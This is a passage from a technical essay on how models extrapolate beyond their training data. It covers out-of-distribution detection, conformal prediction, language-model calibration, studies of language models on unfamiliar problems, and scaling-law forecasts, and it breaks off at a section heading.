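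Recent work on transformers has mostly found that they predict constants far from their training data. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) tested models that receive examples of a polynomial in their input and have to continue it. Outside the training range, the predictions levelled off at fixed limits, whatever examples the models received. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves a similar result for transformers that predict missing labels in tables. If new rows are so unusual that the model gives all the known rows equal weight, it makes the same prediction for every new row. Its accuracy is then the share of new rows for which that prediction is correct.

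A constant guess can be useful if the designers choose what it will be. In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, a network predicted the reward for each possible action: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten classes, guessing a class without looking at the image earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant prediction favours declining. As the images became stranger, this network declined more often, and its average reward exceeded that of an ordinary classifier, which almost never declined, by a growing margin. Without such a design, a constant can be harder to notice than a runaway number, because a predicted stopping distance of 6.5 m looks plausible unless someone checks it against the speed.

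### Three ways to detect unfamiliar inputs

The simplest detector flags an input when the classifier's confidence is low. This works to some extent. In Hein and colleagues' tests, the CIFAR-10 classifier was more confident on a random CIFAR-10 image than on a random photo of a house number 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

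A second kind of detector measures how far an input's learned features are from those of the training data, for example with the Mahalanobis distance. It can flag unfamiliar inputs that a classifier labels with high confidence. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a paper on predicting how single cells respond, restates a theorem about models that fit a probability density to ReLU features. Under mild conditions, the density falls to zero as the input moves outward along almost any ray, while a classifier's confidence approaches 100% along the same rays.

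In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object that neither score measures whether an input is out-of-distribution. A network can be uncertain about a blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog even if its training set is full of such photographs. Features can also fail to show that an input is unfamiliar. A network that learned only to tell cats from dogs need not represent what distinguishes both from foxes, so it may give a fox the features of a typical dog. Li and colleagues argue that larger models, more data and better estimates of uncertainty do not remove these errors.

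The third approach trains several networks, called an ensemble, and treats disagreement among them as a warning. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, trained 100 small networks that differed only in their random seeds. Every training input was exactly 0 or 1, and the correct output equaled the input. All the networks did well on those two inputs, but their predictions varied widely for inputs between 0 and 1, so the disagreement correctly revealed a gap in the data. When the researchers added a little noise to the training inputs, the predictions in the gap became much more alike.

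Networks can also make similar predictions that are all wrong, because they share an inductive bias. In Rocha and colleagues' test with 1/r², the ordinary networks' disagreement at new distances was only 9% of their error. Every ReLU network extrapolates in a straight line, and these networks had all learned similar slopes.

Even a perfect measure of distance from the training data would not show which questions can be answered from those data. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on sin(x² + y²) at points between 1 and 2.2 from the centre, and tested them at points between 2.2 and 4 from it. The sine repeats every 2π, or about 6.28. At 3 from the centre, x² + y² is 9, and the sine is the same as for 9 − 6.28 = 2.72, which lies inside the training range. At 2.4 from the centre, x² + y² is 5.76, and subtracting 6.28 gives −0.52, which lies outside it. Someone who knows that the function repeats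 in this way could answer 56.3% of the test questions from the training data, and on average these questions are further from the training data than the rest. Distance from the training data and ensemble disagreement both tended to rank them as more doubtful.

A program that searched through formulas recovered the exact rule from the training points alone. Its building blocks included the sine function, and when the researchers removed sine, the program returned a wrong formula. That formula fitted the training data noticeably worse, a warning sign that was absent for the neural networks because their training losses were low.

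### Why no detector works for every kind of shift

Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024, extending a 2022 paper) that no algorithm can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input from familiar examples alone. The basic difficulty arises when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose a detector must recognize one car's drives by speed alone. Its training examples all come from that car, whose speeds are spread evenly between 20 and 50 km/h, but in use half the drives come from a second car. If the second car always goes faster than 60 km/h, the best detector accepts every speed up to 50. If the second car's speeds are spread evenly between 40 and 50 km/h, a drive at 45 is three times as likely to come from it as from the first car, so the best detector rejects that speed. The training data are the same in both cases, so any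 algorithm will produce the same detector for both, and that detector will be poor in at least one of them.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, note that infinitely many boundaries between the two are consistent with any finite set of examples. The data therefore underdetermine the detector as well as the model.

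They also show that a modest further assumption can make detection possible. Suppose every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance, say 5 km/h, from every familiar one. A detector that accepts only inputs within 5 km/h of a training example will then never accept an unfamiliar input, and with enough training data it will hardly ever reject a familiar one. Detection is also possible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap and the probability density has no sudden jumps.

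Fang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for images whose content and style clearly differ from those of the training set. This may be why detectors do well on many standard tests, where the unfamiliar images come from a visibly different collection. The engineer can't rely on such a clear difference, because an untested speed of 51 km/h is very close to a tested speed of 50 km/h.

### Conformal prediction

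Conformal prediction puts an interval around each prediction and guarantees how often these intervals will contain the right answer. It can be used with any model, even a bad one.

To get 90% intervals for the original straight line, the engineer makes 99 new test drives between 20 and 50 km/h, records the size of the line's error on each, and uses the 90th smallest error as the margin on either side of every prediction. The 90% guarantee requires the drive being predicted to be exchangeable with the 99 test drives, meaning that any order of the 100 drives is equally likely. Its error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the margin.

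The margin is about 1.11 m. Inside the range, about 90% of the intervals contain the true distance, and the misses all occur between about 33.5 and 36.5 km/h, where the line's error is largest. Above about 56 km/h, no interval contains the true distance. At 130 km/h, the interval runs from 39.4 to 41.6 m, but the car needs 84.5 m.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), by Tibshirani and colleagues, extends the method to covariate shift. Each recorded error counts in proportion to its importance weight q(x)/p(x), and the new case is counted as an infinite error with its own weight. If the 99 recorded drives each have weight 1 and the new one has weight 20, its share of the total is 20/119, or 17%. That exceeds the 10% of misses that a 90% interval allows, so the interval is infinitely wide. This interval is useless as a prediction, but it shows that the old data contain too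 little information about the new case.

This protection depends on the weights. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that the ratio must be known exactly or approximated well, which is difficult when there are many inputs. The protection also fails under concept shift. For example, if nobody records that the road is wet, the intervals stay as narrow as before.

Ordinary conformal intervals tolerate small shifts, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes. By the definition of total variation, if the new case's distribution differs from the old one by a total variation distance of TV, the chance that an interval contains the true value changes by at most TV. A 90% guarantee therefore falls to no less than 85% if the distance is 0.05. If the old and new inputs don't overlap at all, the distance is 1 and there is no guarantee.

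### Language models' confidence in unfamiliar territory

A language model's confidence can be measured from the words or numbers in its output, or from the probabilities it assigns to tokens. Either measure is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 are right, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points.

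*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, tested 11 popular models. On average, their confidence exceeded their accuracy, and the gap was larger on hard tasks. On the easiest tasks, they were underconfident. This pattern suggests that stated confidence falls too little when accuracy falls, though difficulty is not the same as distance from the training data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that larger models are better at judging their own answers, but that their calibration is worse on complex and out-of-distribution tasks.

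Some of the overconfidence comes from later stages of training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, stated confidence bunched near the top of the scale. Adding a training stage before reinforcement learning made stated confidence more spread out. With one reinforcement learning method, the extra stage also raised the rank correlation between a model's average confidence on a set of problems and its accuracy on them. The correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.98 in mathematics, but only from 0.55 to 0.64 in general reasoning.

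Calibration learned on one kind of task partly carries over to others. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence before and after working on mathematics problems, then tested them on science and general-knowledge questions. Their calibration improved there too, but it was still noticeably off. On one set of factual questions, the models were right only about 5% of the time, which left few correct answers for judging their confidence.

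Training a model for calibration on the wrong data can also lower its accuracy. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), calibration did not reduce accuracy on five language benchmarks when the calibration and evaluation data matched. When they did not match, average accuracy was 21.5 points lower than in the matched case with one method and 2.3 points lower with the paper's own method. Overconfidence was again the main type of error.

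*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a correction to models' confidence on language groups that were not used to fit it. The calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' raw token probabilities. But a variant that was well calibrated on familiar data did worse than the raw probabilities when the researchers moved it from one area of mathematics to another. The paper notes that its statistical guarantee no longer applies after such a shift. Someone has to check a sample of a model's answers on a new kind of task to find out whether its stated confidence can be trusted there.

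## Language models on unfamiliar problems

It is hard to test the common claim that language models only interpolate, meaning that they answer questions resembling their training text and fail on anything really new. That text covers much of what people have ever written, and the result depends on what counts as new. If exact wording counts, nearly everything a chatbot does is extrapolation, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 different sequences of 20 words and almost every long question is new. But if the support of the training distribution includes every text that a person might have written, it includes proofs that nobody has thought of yet, and almost nothing is extrapolation.

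To test the claim, researchers therefore have to specify how a problem is new. It may combine known steps in a new way, need more steps, nest them more deeply, or use rare notation. Researchers have studied these differences one at a time, often with small models whose training data they controlled.

### Programs at a known distance from the training set

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, generated every formula that applies up to six operations, such as addition, division and sine, to a single variable x. Removing duplicates and invalid formulas left about 7 million, and they trained small transformers on samples of a million. For each formula, the model received 1,000 input-output pairs and had to write a formula that produced them.

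The researchers measured distance in two ways. Structural distance compares how two formulas are built, and behavioural distance compares the shapes of their graphs. For positive x, the formulas x·x and exp(log x + log x) have the same graph but quite different structures. For each measure, they found the centre of the collection and trained a model only on the 80% of formulas closest to it. They then tested the model on new formulas from that inner region and from the outer 20%.

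| Distance measure | Attempts allowed | Solved, inner region | Solved, outer region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 1 | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Structure | 1 | 18.8% | 13.0% |
| Structure | 10 | 41.6% | 30.5% |

New structure cut the success rate by 30%, while new behaviour made no difference. Larger models did better in both regions but had a wider structural gap. Some of that gap may exist because the outer formulas are harder, for instance because they are longer, rather than because they are far from the training data. No comparison model was trained on the outer formulas to test this.

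Voigt and colleagues also trained models on one mix of formulas and tested them on another. On average, the problems the models solved were closer to a training example than the ones they failed. When the training set varied in both structure and behaviour, the model solved about 19% of every test set. A model trained on a set chosen only for varied behaviour solved 30.5% of the problems in tests of the same kind but about 10% in the others. The researchers conclude that the models interpolate between nearby examples, though this explanation fits the structural results better than the behavioural ones. The models also had to write each formula without any intermediate working.

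### New combinations of known steps

Most leading language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested whether models that do this can combine familiar steps in new ways. They trained models from scratch on two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Applying both turns APPLE into NCCYR, then CCYRN.

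Language models learned to apply two operations in sequence to a string of letters: shifting each letter 13 places through the alphabet, and moving the first letter to the end. When the training data contained three of the four possible ordered pairs and the test used the fourth, moving the first letter to the end twice, the share of fully correct solutions fell from 100% to 0.01%. The models wrote the right steps every time but then almost always gave the wrong answer. Other models learned the two operations in one order and were tested on the other. They kept to the order from training regardless of the instructions, so their steps were always wrong, but their answers were always right because both orders give the same result (APPLE becomes CCYRN).

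Changing the length had a similar effect. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, often because they added or dropped letters to match the training length.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Their experiments show that a model can write correct steps without using them. But three combinations of two operations give a model very little evidence that operations can be combined freely. Performance also recovered quickly when the researchers added the missing combination to the training data, in about 15 of every 100,000 examples. Training data drawn from much of the web presumably contains most common combinations more often than that. The researchers found similar failures when they fine-tuned two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but they used the same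 narrow kind of data.

They also prove that the expected loss in use is at most the training loss plus 2B times the total variation distance, plus a term for sampling error, where B is the largest possible loss. If none of the test combinations occurred in training, the distance is 1 and this upper limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss, so the result does not show that models must fail on new combinations.

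### Varied data and abstract rules

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) varied the diversity of the training data. Their models saw one example of a pattern and had to complete a second example. After "cat dog dog, sun map", the right answer is "map", because the pattern is ABB. After "cat dog cat, sun map", it is "sun", because the pattern is ABA.

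In some training sets, each word played only one role. If "dog" is always a B word, a model given "dog" in third place can identify the pattern as ABB without comparing any words. The test reversed the roles, so "dog" came first and third. A model that relies on the word alone will still choose ABB and get the answer wrong, but one that compares the words will get it right.

Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 words, each in a fixed role, scored close to 100% on ordinary test questions but failed the reversed ones. Models trained with much larger vocabularies passed both tests, even when every word had a fixed role in training. The ordinary test could not distinguish the two kinds of model, just as driving below 50 km/h cannot show whether brakes overheat at higher speeds.

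Li and Webb also examined the models' internal activity. They estimated the average activity that marks a word as A or as B, swapped one for the other, and counted how often the answer changed to match. A high rate means the model represents the role (A or B) separately from the word. The rate was near zero after training on 200 different examples and 100% after training on 100,000. With 100 words, it was 5% when the data contained two patterns and 95% when they contained ten. Much simpler networks without the transformer's attention mechanism behaved the same way, so the variety of the data mattered more than the architecture.

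This helps explain why Zhao and colleagues' models failed so completely, since their training data were about as uniform as such data can be. But completing a three-word pattern is a very simple task, and no one has done the same experiment for mathematical reasoning.

### Longer problems and deeper ones

A calculation can be long without being deep. It is long if it takes many steps, and deep if many subproblems are open at once, each waiting for the answer to another. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests length and depth separately, using arithmetic that keeps only the last digit of each result. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), a model works out double(2) = 4, then square(4) = 6, then add(6, 1) = 7.

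One experiment compared two ways of training the same small transformer. The chain-of-thought model had the whole calculation written so far in its context at every step. The recursive model worked on each subproblem in a separate context that contained only that subproblem, and passed back only the answer. For the length test, neither model was trained on calculations longer than 595 tokens.

| Length, as a multiple of the training limit | Chain-of-thought model | Recursive model |
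|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| above 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The chain-of-thought model's accuracy soon fell to the level of guessing among the ten possible answers. Its accuracy fell more gradually as depth increased, while the recursive model stayed accurate at every depth tested.

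Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer that sees the whole calculation can carry out the recursive method with only a constant factor more parameters, so the chain-of-thought model did not fail for lack of capacity. But a model that sees everything can also learn simpler rules that happen to work in training. To demonstrate this, they built training sets in which the result of one inner subproblem always equalled the final answer. On problems where the two differed, the chain-of-thought model copied the inner result in 92.7% of cases and was right in 7.0%. The recursive model, which could not see that result when it gave its answer, was right in 87.3%.

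Taken as a whole, a calculation five times longer than any in training is far from the training data, but it may consist entirely of subproblems that the recursive model was trained on. Its distance from the data depends on how the calculation is represented, as it did for the engineer's speeds. The recursive model's accuracy fell only on the longest calculations, where some of the subproblems were longer than any in training.

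### The dispute over reasoning puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) is the best-known test of how models handle longer problems. It gave four kinds of puzzle to commercial models trained to write long chains of thought, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

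Ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both scored zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of room left. Supplying the solution method did not help. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that performance on the Tower of Hanoi breaks down at about eight disks.

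Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that much of the collapse came from the test. River-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of passengers had no solution because the boat was too small, yet the models scored zero for not solving them. In the Tower of Hanoi, a full list of moves for 13 or more disks would not fit into the 64,000 tokens allowed. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, nearly all the answers were correct, though there were few trials.

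The river crossing objection is decisive for those puzzles. The length limit explains less of the failure on the Tower of Hanoi, because the models failed at around eight disks, where the list of 255 moves takes about 2,500 tokens. Lawsen suggests that the models cut their answers short before reaching the limit. The program is also weak evidence, because the puzzle is a standard textbook exercise whose solution must appear many times in the training data.

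A simpler explanation is that rare errors add up over many moves. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time and never notices a mistake. Its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 raised to the number of moves, which is 73% for five disks, 8% for eight and 0.003% for ten. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, although the model is equally good at every move. A low score on long puzzles therefore doesn't show that a model has reached the limit of what it can understand. It may only need to be more accurate at each step, or to check its work.

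### Obscure programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on familiar problems in five programming languages that few people use, including Brainfuck, which has eight one-character commands, and Whitespace, where only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. The 80 problems range from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The best models solved all of them in Python. In the obscure languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even with five rounds of error messages from running its code. Adding three worked examples to the instructions raised the average score by 0.8 percentage points.

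The failures differed between programming languages. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, usually wrote Brainfuck programs that ran but did the wrong thing, while almost none of its Whitespace programs ran.

Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested coding agents on the same problems in four of the languages. The agents could edit files, run programs any number of times, and submit up to three answers per problem. Both studies tested GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting.

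| Language | Public projects on GitHub | One answer, no running of code | Five rounds of feedback | Agent with unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

For comparison, Python has about 685,000 projects. Scarcity alone cannot explain the early failures, since GPT-5.4 went from solving almost none of the problems to solving almost all of them without any more training on these languages. It also did not determine which languages were hardest for the agents. All six agents in the second study did better in Whitespace than in Brainfuck, although Brainfuck has 16 times as many projects.

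The strongest agents often avoided writing the unfamiliar language, Brainfuck, directly. They wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code, tested the result, and corrected the Python. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters, which passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus solved 27 instead of 64.

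Weaker agents did not benefit from a written description of the method. A small library of Python tools for generating code, with no solutions included, raised the number of Brainfuck problems Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved from 12 to 64. The still weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7 with the same tools, and unlimited runs did not help it much either. The tools made the task more familiar only for agents that could already combine them.

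### Open mathematical problems

The problems discussed so far all had known solutions. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 open mathematical problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs come with a version that the program Lean can check line by line.

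The solved problems listed in International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* include the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems, and the free group factor problem, which had been open since the 1940s.

If nobody had found these solutions before, they cannot have been in the training data. Specialists are very unlikely to have overlooked a published proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but they can miss solutions to less famous problems. In work by Feng, Trinh and colleagues that Sharma and Chopra cite, Google's Gemini addressed 13 of 700 supposedly open problems, 8 of them by finding a solution already in the literature.

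The proofs are also relevant to the dispute over puzzles. A single wrong step makes a proof invalid, so a long proof that passes Lean's check is a long chain of reasoning without an error. Whatever limited the 2025 models to eight disks was therefore not a permanent limit on how many correct steps a language model can produce.

About 9% of the problems led to a published result. Nobody has measured how far each problem was from known mathematics, so this figure doesn't measure how well the model extrapolates. It would be useful to know whether the solved problems were closer to existing proofs than the unsolved ones, as Voigt and colleagues found for formulas. Finding out would require a list of the failures as well as the successes.

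### What could explain the successes

One explanation is that the model combined familiar steps in a new way. If a proof has 50 steps and each could be any of 1,000 standard moves, there are 10^150 possible proofs, and the training data can contain only a minute share of them. So a proof can be new, and even famous, without any new kind of step. If this explanation is right, models should solve problems for which existing techniques are enough and fail on those that need a new concept. This is hard to use for forecasting, because mathematicians often don't know which kind a problem is until someone solves it. Zhao and colleagues' small models also show that a model can learn the steps without being able to combine them.

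Search with a checker could account for much of the rest. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and a checker recognizes success, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. In the experiment with formulas, ten attempts at structurally new problems succeeded more often (30.5%) than one attempt at familiar ones (18.8%). This explanation predicts success in mathematics and programming, where checking is quick, and much less in ordinary research, where it may take months to learn whether an idea was right. It also predicts that search will fail when the chance of success per attempt is practically zero. GPT-5.4 solved no Whitespace problem in eight independent attempts without feedback. The agents did better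 partly because running a program shows what went wrong as well as whether it worked.

OpenAI says nearly every October paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. So people did not usually pick the best of many separate runs, but the agent could still have tried and rejected many ideas within a single run.

Reinforcement learning may have made these problems less unfamiliar than they look. The model learns from its own successful attempts, so its training data includes solutions that no person wrote. A problem far from all human writing may therefore be close to one that the model solved in training. If this is the main explanation, progress should be fastest where a computer can grade the answers, and a model should improve quickly on a new kind of problem after a little training on it. The quick recovery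 in Zhao and colleagues' experiment fits the second prediction, although they trained the model on correct answers instead of using rewards. Only OpenAI can check how much of the October results this explains, because outsiders don't have the model or its training data.

Another possibility, suggested by Li and Webb's experiment, is that varied data lead a model to learn rules that do not depend on particular words or symbols. If so, renaming the variables in a problem or reversing a familiar association should make little difference to the model's performance, and a more varied training set should help more than a larger one of the same kind. The formula experiment supports the second prediction, since the most varied training set gave the most even results.

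These explanations are compatible, and several probably apply to the coding agents. The agents combined familiar Python with an unfamiliar set of commands, checked their work with an interpreter, and had presumably learned to debug programs through reinforcement learning. The existing experiments cannot show how much each factor contributed.

### What is left of "only interpolation"

Language models can do more than repeat or lightly edit answers from their training data. Nobody had published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture before October 2026.

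Defenders of the claim can reply that such a proof is still interpolation in a suitable representation, because every step follows a pattern that occurs in the training data. They may be right, since the network that received sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs could continue a wave for this reason. But every proof by a human mathematician also consists of steps that earlier mathematicians would have recognized as valid. If those proofs count as interpolation too, the claim is compatible with a model solving any problem and gives no reason to expect failure.

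The claim becomes useful again if someone chooses the measure of distance before the test and predicts that accuracy will fall as distance grows. For formulas, that prediction held when distance was measured by structure but not when it was measured by behaviour. For long calculations, it held for the model that saw everything but not for the recursive model, which remained almost perfect at more than twice the training length. Which distance matters depends on the method a model has learned, which researchers usually don't know.

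Mathematics is also a favourable case for going beyond the data, because the axioms and definitions settle whether a theorem is true. A model that reasons well enough needs no further information. But no amount of reasoning about slow drives will show the engineer whether the brakes overheat at higher speeds. Even a model that can prove the Unique Games Conjecture would still need someone to drive the car faster, or some other evidence about its brakes.

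## Forecasting capabilities from compute

A company that plans to train a model with a hundred times more computation than any before it cannot test that model in advance, but it can train many small models and extrapolate from their results. To do this, it fits a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Like the engineer's line, a scaling law is a model fitted to data. Each example is a training run, the input is compute, and the output is usually the cross-entropy loss. Forecasters measure how far a prediction is from the data in factors of ten of compute.

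### The constants in a scaling law

The usual formula is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b}$$

where C is compute and L is the loss. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. It is above zero because text is never fully predictable: many different words could follow "She opened the". Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, identify it with the entropy of natural text, a measure of this unpredictability. The rest of the loss, a·C^(−b), is the part that more compute can remove. The constant a is the size of that part when C is 1, and b sets how fast it shrinks, since each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 10^(−b).

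The value of b depends on the assumed L∞. In a survey of published fits, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds that nearly all studies without an L∞ term report a b of about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the whole loss by 11%. For only the part of the loss above L∞, b is about 0.154, so ten times the compute cuts that part by 30%.

Suppose a company's training runs cover two factors of ten, and C is 1 for the smallest run. The curves 1.8 + 1.2·C^(−0.155) and 1.5 + 1.49·C^(−0.114) fit these runs about equally well:

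| Compute | Loss if L∞ = 1.8 | Loss if L∞ = 1.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.99 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 2.64 | 2.65 | 0.01 |
| 100 (largest run) | 2.39 | 2.38 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 2.09 | 2.02 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.94 | 1.81 | 0.13 |

At 100 times the compute of the largest run, the difference in predicted loss is about seven times as large as it ever was among the runs. Because loss falls so slowly, even a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Reaching a loss of 2.0 takes about 105,000 units of compute if L∞ is 1.8 and about 14,000 if it is 1.5. Reaching 1.7 is impossible if L∞ is 1.8 and takes about 45 million units if it is 1.5.

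### An early law and its revision

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) presented the best-known early scaling laws for language models, based on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Loss fell as a power of compute, with no sign of levelling off, and some of the trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that these trends could not continue forever, because their formulas contradicted each other at larger amounts of compute. One formula predicted that loss would fall with compute, C, as C^(−0.05). But the amount of training text in their recommended runs grew so slowly that, according to their formula for data, loss could fall only as about C^(−0.03). Starting at around 10^24 operations, give or take a factor of ten, the first formula would predict a lower loss than the second allowed.

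The first part of "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) to need revision was its advice on how to spend compute. For ten times the compute, the paper recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they built Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much training text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

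Much of the error came from the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training changes the parameters. Developers usually shrink it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all the runs in their fit, so when a model was stopped early, the steps were still large and its loss was higher than it would have been with a schedule matched to the shorter run. This made short training look worse than it was. More runs with the same schedule would not have revealed the problem.

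The revised law also had a flaw, because the program used to fit one of Hoffmann and colleagues' formulas stopped too early, as one of the paper's lead authors later confirmed. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the data for 240 runs from a graph and refitted the formula, which predicts loss from the number of parameters and tokens. The refit raised L∞ from 1.69 to 1.82. For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, both versions predict a loss of 2.53. For a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, which takes a million times the compute, the original predicts 1.79 and the refit 1.88. The original margin of error for how to divide compute between model size and training text was also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have taken about 600,000 runs, when there were probably fewer than 500.

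### Predicting GPT-4's loss

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success of a scaling law. The company fitted the three-constant formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from it, the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate. The small runs covered about six factors of ten in compute, so the extrapolation over another four was long but still shorter than the range of the data.

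The conditions were favourable for forecasting GPT-4's performance from smaller models. OpenAI had trained the small models with the same methods as GPT-4, so they differed from it in little except scale. It had also designed those methods to behave predictably at different scales.

OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Accuracy on another task, Hindsight Neglect, had been falling as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

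### Why loss is easier to project than ability

Loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, most of which have little to do with any particular skill. Kaplan and colleagues compared it to economic growth, which can be smooth without indicating which inventions are behind it.

In useful tasks, by contrast, errors often add up over many steps, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. If a model gets each of a task's 20 steps right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and doesn't repair its mistakes, it completes the task with probability p^20. That is about 0.000001 if p is 0.5, 0.12 if p is 0.9, and 0.82 if p is 0.99.

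Now suppose that the loss per step, −ln p, halves with every tenfold increase in compute:

| Compute | Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 71% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 84% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 42% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 65% |

On a test with 100 such tasks, the two smallest models would probably score zero. A forecaster who saw only those scores would have no trend to extend, even though the loss per step was falling predictably. Small errors in predicting p also cause large errors in predicting the success rate. A model with a per-step accuracy of 97% completes 54% of the tasks, and one with 95% completes 36%.

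The logarithm of the success rate is easier to project because it equals −20 times the loss per step, so it changes as smoothly as the loss does. This is presumably why OpenAI projected the logarithm of HumanEval pass rates. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so OpenAI had to restrict the fit to problems that every small model solved at least once in many attempts. This excludes abilities that small models lack entirely.

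### The dispute over emergent abilities

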